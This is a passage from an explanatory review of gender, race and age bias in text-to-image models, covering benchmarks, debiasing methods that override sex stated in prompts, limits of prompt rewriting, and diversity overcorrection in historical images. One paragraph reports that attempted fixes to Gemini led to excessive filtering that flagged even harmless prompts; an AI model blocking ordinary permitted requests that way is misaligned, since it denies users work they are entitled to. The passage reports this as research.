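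Because the benchmark scores each attribute on its own, it can't detect missing combinations. A model that drew only White women, Black women, East Asian men and South Asian men, in equal numbers, would score 100 for both sex and race against equal targets, although half of the eight possible groups would never appear. Its combined disparity, as Shen and colleagues measure it, would be .14, well above the .06 they found after finetuning for both attributes together.

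Race words aren't the only ones that change the balance of men and women. Plitsis and colleagues built a program that looks for neutral-sounding prompts with a strong skew. A language model writes the prompt a piece at a time, and at each step the program keeps the versions with the highest value of

log P(s) + λ · log P(man | s)

where P(s) measures how natural the prompt s sounds to the language model, and λ sets how much weight the skew gets. A small classifier estimates the chance of a man from the U-Net's internal activations, averaged over several images. To look for prompts that favour women, the program replaces "man" with "woman". The team discarded prompts that gave the person's sex away.

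They ran the search on SD 1.5, on Shen and colleagues' finetuned version and on DiffLens, a 2025 method that edits the model's activations during generation. The table shows the average share of men in the images.

| Prompts | SD 1.5 | Fairness finetuning | DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 53% | 49% | 31% |
| Written by a language model, no search | 69% | 59% | 44% |
| Found by searching for men | 91% | 76% | 67% |
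| Found by searching for women | 34% | 58% | 29% |

In the first row, male and female stereotypes cancel out even for plain SD 1.5, as they did in Friedrich and colleagues' audit, so the finetuned model's 49% isn't evidence of success by itself. The last two rows are more informative. Changing the context shifts the share of men by 57 percentage points in SD 1.5 and by 18 in the finetuned model, so finetuning removes much of the effect of context. The classifier learned from the original SD 1.5, however, so the search may work less well on the other two models. The finetuned model still draws men in three quarters of the images for the prompts that favour them.

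Small details in a prompt can shift the gender balance of the images. In Plitsis and colleagues' sample images from the finetuned model, a "futuristic lab scientist" in a lab coat and goggles is always a woman, and a "bespectacled scientist" among beakers and complex equipment is always a man. The scenes in BIGbench's prompts contain many such details, so a method's score on a type of prompt also depends on which scenes are used.

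## Prompts that state a person's sex, race or age

Most of the tests so far used prompts that leave the person's sex, race or age open. When a user types "a male nurse", a debiasing method shouldn't change the sex. The benchmark papers by Luo and colleagues didn't check whether the three main methods override a stated sex, race or age, but tests of related methods show that some often do. A method that rewrites prompts also relies on the image model to follow them.

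### The explicit bias score

Luo and colleagues score these prompts with the explicit bias score, which is the share of images that show the stated attribute:

S = correct images / all images

If 92% of the images for "photo of a White vendor" show White people, that prompt scores 92 out of 100. The totals are weighted averages, as with the implicit bias score. Each explicit prompt states one of two sexes, four races or three age groups, so explicit prompts outnumber implicit ones by almost nine to one.

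A model that ignored the added word would still score well above 0. It would draw the same mix of people for "male nurse" and "female nurse", so its scores for the two prompts would average 50. The average would be 25 across the four races and 33 across the three age groups.

| Prompts | SD 1.5 | SDXL | PixArt-Σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 87.91 | 92.53 | 95.67 |
| Occupations | 92.60 | 96.40 | 98.05 |
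| Traits | 90.96 | 92.82 | 97.89 |
| Relationships | 64.62 | 75.33 | 83.30 |
| Intimate relationships only | 55.24 | 61.67 | 73.10 |

Ten further runs of SD 1.5 had overall scores between 87.45 and 88.72, so chance has little effect on the overall score. Among occupations, SD 1.5 did worst on protective services such as firefighters and soldiers (81.78) and best on legal jobs (95.89).

Of the eight models without debiasing, PixArt-Σ has the highest explicit score but the lowest implicit score. A model can therefore draw the person a user asks for, yet produce a very skewed mix of people when the prompt doesn't state sex, race or age.

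The intimate category covers pairs of friends as well as husbands and wives. Luo and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few pictures of several people together, especially people from different groups. Pairs are also harder because the model must get two people right. If an image counts only when both are right, a score of 55 would require each person to be right about 74% of the time.

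All eight models failed on "one East Asian husband with one White wife", but they mostly succeeded when the husband was White and the wife East Asian. If the errors came only from assigning each race to the wrong person, both prompts should fail about equally often. The difference suggests that the models have a default pairing that the prompt doesn't override. Luo and colleagues link the failure to a stereotype that East Asian men struggle to find partners of other races. They illustrate it with sample images, not counts, so exactly how often it occurs is unclear.

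### The missing scores for debiased models

Neither BIGbench nor BiasIG gives an explicit bias score for Fair Diffusion, PreciseDebias or fairness finetuning, because the methods target only implicit bias.

There is little reason to expect a method designed for neutral prompts to improve the results for prompts that state a person's sex, race or age, but it can still make them worse. These tests don't show whether any of the three methods reduces explicit bias or increases it. BiasIG recommends that future methods optimise diversity and prompt-following together, which would require measuring both.

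### What each method might do with "a male nurse"

For the prompt "a male nurse" and a 50/50 target, Fair Diffusion's lookup table would steer half of the images towards "female person", as it would for "a male firefighter". If SD 1.5 always draws a man for the unedited prompt, and steering towards women succeeds in a share f of attempts, the share of men is 1 − f/2. At a success rate of 92%, the minimum that the original gender test implied for all-male occupations, 54% of the "male nurses" would be men. The real figure is probably higher, because the word "male" in the prompt counteracts the steering.

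A model that rewrites prompts can still add a race to "a male nurse", since the prompt gives only the person's sex. "A Hispanic male nurse" would be a good rewrite, but "a female male nurse" would contradict the user. PreciseDebias could produce either, because its training included no prompts to leave unchanged. VersusDebias's training included such prompts, so it should seldom contradict the user.

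The debiasing in a finetuned model can't be turned off for a prompt like "a male nurse". The model was rewarded for producing a balanced mix for occupations, but it wasn't taught when every image should show a man. The word "male" may still be enough to produce only men, as "woman" was enough to produce women when Shen and colleagues asked for a painting of a woman, but that was a single prompt. The model also tends to blend male and female features, which could affect how the nurse looks.

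### Debiasing that erases the stated sex

The closest measurements come from methods that edit text vectors. In *SANER*, Hirota, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested debiasVL's projection on SD 2.1 with prompts such as "A photo of a female doctor". They generated 100 images per prompt and had people label them. The model drew the requested sex every time without debiasing, but with the projection it did so in only 58% of images for prompts that specified women and 79% for prompts that specified men.

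The projection removes the gender direction even from prompts that state a sex. If it had completely erased the difference between "a female doctor" and "a male doctor", the two success rates would add up to 100%. They add up to 137%, so the U-Net still received some information about the requested sex.

Hirota and colleagues' own method, SANER, is trained to change only descriptions that don't state a person's sex. A program makes captions such as "A woman is eating salad" neutral by replacing "woman" with "person". A small network learns to adjust the neutral caption's vector so that it is equally similar to the vectors of the "woman" and "man" versions. A second loss keeps the vectors of the original captions, including those that state a sex, close to their original values. With SANER, SD 2.1 always generated people of the sex stated in the prompt.

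Zhao, Li and colleagues ran a similar test on SDXL with 83 occupations in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025). The test included DeAR and Prompt-Debias, two earlier methods for CLIP-style models, and SFID, which replaces the most gender-related numbers in a vector with neutral averages. Their own method, SPD, removes several gender directions and adds back a neutral average. The table converts both teams' measures of skew on neutral prompts into pairwise disparity.

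| Model | Method | Wrong sex when stated | Gender disparity on neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 2.1 | None | 0% | .72 |
| SD 2.1 | debiasVL's projection | 32% | .66 |
| SD 2.1 | SANER | 0% | .55 |
| SDXL | None | 2.4% | .67 |
| SDXL | DeAR | 44.6% | 1.00 |
| SDXL | Prompt-Debias | 42.5% | .66 |
| SDXL | SFID | 0.8% | .63 |
| SDXL | SPD | 0.8% | .57 |

With DeAR, the error rates for male and female prompts differed by 89.3 percentage points, exactly twice the average error. The error rate must therefore have been 0% for one sex and 89.3% for the other. The model drew almost everyone as the same sex, regardless of the prompt.

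SANER and SPD preserve the stated sex, but they leave most of the skew on neutral prompts in place. SPD's low error rate is surprising, because it also removes gender directions. Perhaps the edit changes little of the text information that SDXL's U-Net uses, which would also explain why the neutral images changed so little.

*Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) also reports that debiasing need not make a model worse at following prompts that state a person's sex. Its method lowered the share of images showing the wrong sex from 0.84% to 0.06% on SD 1.4 and from 0.78% to 0.60% on SD 2.1, and it reduced gender skew on prompts that don't state a sex.

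Stable Diffusion evidently follows a stated sex very well in simple prompts with one person. SD 1.5's score of 92.60 for occupations covers race and age as well as sex, and Luo and colleagues found that every model did best on sex and worst on age.

### Defaults and obedience in newer models

IMPLICIT-Bench, from September 2026, tests which attributes image models show by default and whether they show the ones a prompt states. Dai and colleagues built its 1,831 sets of three prompts from recorded stereotypes. Each set has a neutral prompt, such as "A person sprinting on a track field", a version that adds the stereotypical attribute (here "Black") and a version that adds its opposite ("White"). The team generated three images per prompt, and a vision-language model judged which of the two attributes, if either, each image showed.

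With neutral prompts, 52.5% of Qwen-Image's pictures showed the stereotype and 5.4% showed the opposite. The next table groups the scenes by how many of their three neutral-prompt images showed the stereotype, which indicates how strong the model's default is. The last row gives the group with the strongest default for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (SD 3).

| Model | Neutral images with the stereotype | Requests for the stereotype that succeed | Requests for the opposite that succeed | Requests for the opposite that yield the stereotype |
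|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0 of 3 | 37.7% | 38.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen-Image | 1 or 2 of 3 | 80.9% | 53.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen-Image | 3 of 3 | 97.3% | 53.5% | 31.0% |
| SD 3 | 3 of 3 | 96.4% | 37.8% | 47.6% |

Qwen-Image succeeds on about 53% of requests for the opposite of its default, whether the default is weak or strong. Most failed images show neither attribute when the default is weak, but most show the stereotype that the user asked the model to avoid when it is strong. The low success rates in the first row probably reflect attributes that are hard to draw or recognise, such as nationality.

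These figures describe difficult cases, because Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 candidate scenes and kept those in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype. Many of the attributes, such as "smart" or "dumb" for a chess player, are also unrelated to sex, race or age. Even the gender category includes a contrast between "wealthy" and "homeless" gentlemen. The 53.5% therefore does not estimate how often Qwen-Image would draw "a male nurse" correctly.

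The team tested OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2 only on neutral prompts, so the test doesn't show how well they follow requests that go against their defaults. Those defaults were also stereotyped, with average ratings of 3.49 for GPT Image 2 and 3.16 for Nano Banana 2 on a scale from 0 to 5.

### The ceiling on prompt rewriting

A rewriter can change who appears only if the image model acts on the added words. Suppose it requests the less common group in a share w of its prompts. The model draws that group in a share a of those images and the usual group in a share r. When the prompt asks for the usual group, the model draws it in a share s. Among images that show either group, the less common one then makes up

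w·a / [w·a + w·r + (1 − w)·s]

This leaves out the few images in which a request for the usual group produces the other one. With the figures for Qwen-Image's strongest defaults, a rewriter that requests each side equally often gets

0.5 × 0.535 / [0.5 × 0.535 + 0.5 × 0.310 + 0.5 × 0.973] = 0.29

so a perfect 50/50 mix of prompts produces a 29/71 mix of images. For SD 3, the result is 21/79.

A rewriter can compensate by requesting the less common group more often, as VersusDebias does by adding the same word to its list several times. Qwen-Image would need such a request in about 81% of prompts to reach an even split. SD 3 wouldn't reach one even if every prompt included the request, because asking for the opposite of the stereotype produces the stereotype (47.6%) more often than the opposite (37.8%). The less common group's share therefore can't exceed about 44%.

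The ceiling matters much less for the simple prompts in PreciseDebias's test, where the images matched the added gender more than 99% of the time. SD 1.5's average for occupations is 92.6%. Even if it followed requests for the less common group only that often and otherwise drew the usual group, an intended even split would come out at 46/54. An even split would be hard to reach with a prompt rewriter for couples and for scenes with a strong default.

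Dai and colleagues also tested prompt rewriting on Qwen-Image. Rewriting without information about the stereotype reduced the average stereotype rating from 3.39 to 3.01, but the share of images that matched the original prompt fell from 87.5% to 76.4%. When the team supplied the relevant stereotype, the rating fell to 2.60 and 80.4% of images matched. An automatic search found the right stereotype for only 40% of prompts. The rewrites could be vague. For "A mover helping with relocation", the rewrite made with the stereotype supplied added only "regardless of gender".

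### Diversity where identity is fixed

Some prompts imply a person's sex or race without stating it. "The Founding Fathers of the United States" contains no racial term, but it refers to White men. A rewriter that looks only for words such as "male" or "Black" would treat the prompt as neutral.

In February 2024, Google suspended Gemini's generation of images of people after criticism of this kind of error. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the system, designed to show a diverse range of people, had produced racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and Vikings, as well as female popes. Attempts to correct this led to excessive filtering that flagged even harmless prompts.

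*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measured the problem a few months later, but couldn't include Gemini because of the suspension. It tested DALL-E 3 and SD 2.0 on DoFaiR, a set of 756 groups of participants in historical events. GPT-4o labelled the races or genders in each group using Wikipedia articles. Two people checked 130 of the labels and found about 93% correct.

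The team requested pictures of each group with and without a sentence asking for diversity, then labelled the faces with FairFace. Accuracy is the share of possible demographic groups that an image correctly includes or leaves out. For example, if everyone in an event was White but the image shows White, Black and East Asian people, it correctly includes or leaves out five of FairFace's seven racial groups and scores 71%. Its excess diversity is 29%, because it shows two extra groups out of seven. The table shows the averages for DALL-E 3.

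| Wording | Race: accuracy | Race: excess diversity | Gender: accuracy | Gender: excess diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No request for diversity | 64.9% | 19.0% | 78.4% | 5.2% |
| "from diverse … groups" | 56.6% | 28.4% | 71.7% | 21.3% |
| "irrespective of …" | 56.4% | 31.0% | 69.7% | 21.1% |
| "irrespective of …" with retrieved facts | 69.5% | 14.4% | 79.3% | 0.9% |

Wan and colleagues report that asking for diversity lowered accuracy by 11.03% and raised divergence from the real level of diversity by 181.66%. The second figure averages four relative increases for DALL-E 3, and is large mostly because of gender, where excess diversity started at only 5.2%. In absolute terms, excess diversity rose by 9 to 16 percentage points and accuracy fell by 7 to 9. DALL-E 3 also made many mistakes when prompts didn't ask for diversity.

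The effect on SD 2.0 was smaller. Its racial accuracy fell from 63.7% to 58.6% with the first wording and to 60.8% with the second. For gender, the paper lists identical results for both models with the first wording, probably because of a copying error. DALL-E 3's result is almost the same with the second wording, so an error there wouldn't change the conclusion for that model.

The method in the last row of the table uses a language model to add historical facts from Wikipedia to the prompt. This made the images more accurate than those from prompts that didn't ask for diversity. But the correct answers in the test also come from Wikipedia, so the method might do less well if they came from another source.

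In 2025, Friedrich and colleagues tested a simplified version of Fair Diffusion that steers every image towards a random sex or race, whatever the prompt requests. Their benchmark, DivBench, has 20 subjects who could be of any sex or race, such as "farmer", 20 with a fixed sex, such as "pope", and 20 with a fixed race, such as "Maasai person". Precision is the share of the groups shown that fit the subject, and recall is the share of the groups fitting the subject that are shown.

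On SD 3.5, random steering had lower precision than two versions that first query a language model. In these versions, the program has the model complete a sentence about which genders and racial backgrounds would fit the subject, takes a majority vote over several answers, and uses the result either to steer the image or to rewrite the prompt. Rewriting the prompt had the best precision and recall. This is consistent with the ceiling calculated from SD 3's results, because recall depends on which groups appear, regardless of how evenly they appear.

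Random steering is a harsher test than the original Fair Diffusion, which would steer "pope" only if someone had added it to the lookup table. Friedrich and colleagues also say fairness finetuning is prone to adding diversity where it doesn't belong, but they didn't test that method.

DivBench's results also depend on which attributes it treats as fixed by the prompt. It counts "president of the United States" as male because every president so far has been a man. That is right for past presidents, but a user who wants an imaginary future president could reasonably expect a woman in some of the images. The prompt alone doesn't show which of these the user wants, so even a language model with accurate historical information can't reliably determine it.
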